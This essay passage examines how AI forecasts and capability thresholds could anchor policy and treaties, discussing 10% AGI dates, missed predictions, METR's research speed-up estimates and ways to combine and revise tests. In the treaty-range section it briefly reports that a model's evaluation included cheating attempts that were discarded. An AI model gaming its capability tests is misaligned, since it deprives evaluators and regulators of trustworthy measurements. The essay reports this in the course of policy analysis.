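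People disagree about whether AI progress is behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. Naam calculates that the original forecast overstates the length of the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. They may both be right, because Naam is measuring the length of tasks and Mowshowitz the pace of progress. But this means that supporters and critics of the same forecast can each find a measure that supports their view.

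### The year with a 10% chance

Some campaigners want to publicise the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median year, which leaves an even chance that it arrives sooner. They argue that nobody would accept those odds when the result could be human extinction, and that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, governments would not wait for the odds to reach 50%. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the 10% date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2027, twenty years before the median.

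The basic argument is sound. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of a loss, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of the precaution. If a treaty costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, governments should want it in place once the chance of that loss passes 2%. But 10% has no special status, because the right threshold depends on the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution, and governments disagree about both.

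A system that passes a list of Metaculus tests might pose no danger, so a 10% chance of passing them is not a 10% chance of catastrophe. Campaigners answer that a system this general could automate AI research and soon produce something much more dangerous. But that step is also uncertain. If its probability were one in three, the chance of both would be about 3%, which might still justify a treaty, but campaigners would need to announce that figure rather than 10%.

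Other critics reject the number itself, and one put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 below 1 in 10,000. Few forecasters would put it that low, but early dates depend on the least certain part of a forecast, so two people who share a median of 2040 can disagree by many years about when the chance reaches 10%.

The 10% date would also be hard to use as a deadline because it moves. If AGI had a constant 3% chance of arriving in any year, the 10% date would be about three and a half years away and the median about 23. Each year that passed without AGI would push both dates back by a year. The forecaster would have made no mistake, but the public would see a deadline that never gets closer, much like the repeated last chances in climate policy. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, nine out of ten 10% dates would pass without AGI. Campaigners could avoid some of these problems by announcing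 the chance of AGI over a fixed period, such as the next five years, and explaining in advance that it will probably not arrive in that time.

### When the date is wrong

AI researchers have been missing their predicted dates for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not delivered the impact its researchers had promised, and the government cut most of its support for the field. Overpromising was not the only reason, but the episode shows how a missed prediction can make funders lose trust in a field. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which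 the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts.

Research on false alarms gives a rough idea of the harm a missed date could do. A 2009 study of American tornado warnings by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found a smaller effect in a 2015 laboratory study of weather decisions. People followed advice somewhat less after many false alarms, but adding the probability to the warning helped more than reducing the false alarms did. Both studies dealt with dangers that people know are real. A government that already doubts the danger from AI may dismiss it after only one missed date, as Krishnan's response to GPT-5 suggests.

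The advocates themselves might react differently. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger and colleagues claimed that members of a small religious group recruited more eagerly after a predicted flood did not come. Thomas Kelly examined the archives in 2025 and concluded that the book had misrepresented what happened, so it is poor evidence that people become more committed to their predictions when they fail.

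A date that is too late hurts the forecaster's reputation less at first, because nobody notices the mistake until the event arrives, but it can do more harm to everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, although an error in the set-up reportedly helped. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year. Both forecasts came from well-informed people looking less than a year ahead, and an official who relied on them would have had little reason to hurry.

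### When nobody names a number

A campaigner could avoid all of these errors by saying only that powerful AI may come soon, but "soon" is too vague to hold a government to. People also interpret such words very differently. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to interpret sentences from IPCC reports, in which "very likely" means a chance of more than 90%. Many took it to mean a chance much closer to 50%, even with the official definitions available.

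A numerical threshold lets outsiders judge whether a company has crossed it, which would be impossible if the company had only promised to act when AI sped up research "substantially". Anthropic promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said that it had not reached that point, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to check. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated progress by October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

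The figure did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone raised it by a factor of about 1.8, just short of the threshold. Cotra's reading may still be the better one, since the threshold lies well within METR's margin of error. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. A threshold is harder to check when it depends on what caused a speed-up as well as on whether one occurred.

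### Ranges, judges and revisions

Forecasters can give a range, and the public seems able to cope with one. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one on the BBC News website, and found that a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

In a 2019 experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues, Americans trusted a prediction of sea-level rise more when scientists gave a best and worst case alongside it. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could know the full consequences.

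A treaty cannot take effect over a range, so its drafters have to choose which end counts. If the imaginary 40-hour treaty had applied once the top of METR's interval passed 40 hours, it would have covered Claude Opus 4.6 in February, when the best estimate was 12 hours. If it had applied only once the bottom passed 40 hours, it would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol in June, even with the cheating attempts discarded. Using the bottom rewards developers for keeping measurement poor. Using the top produces more false alarms, but it gives developers a reason to help measure their models well, because a narrower interval could bring the top back below 40 hours.

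Combining several tests reduces the influence of any one of them. If three tests each give the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time. If any single test could trigger the treaty, the chance of a false alarm would be 49%, and if all three had to agree, the chance of missing a real crossing would also be 49%. In practice the errors are not independent, because most AI tests are weighted towards work that a computer can check. Adding Epoch's office tasks or METR's judgement tasks would therefore help more than another coding test.

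Independent judges help only if they can see the evidence and publish what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. OpenAI had the right to review METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty would have to give its inspectors stronger rights than either company gave METR.

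Regulators can revise outdated thresholds on a schedule, and some laws already provide for revision. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold as technology changes, and California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions. But a yearly review may not be frequent enough. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 16 a year, regulators would have to revise the threshold about every five months to keep it within a factor of three of its original meaning. They could instead write a rule that lowers the threshold each year unless members vote to stop it. The Montreal Protocol's members could also tighten their limits quickly, but they were counting tonnes of known chemicals, while AI regulators would have to base the rate of reduction on estimates that range from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 60 a year.
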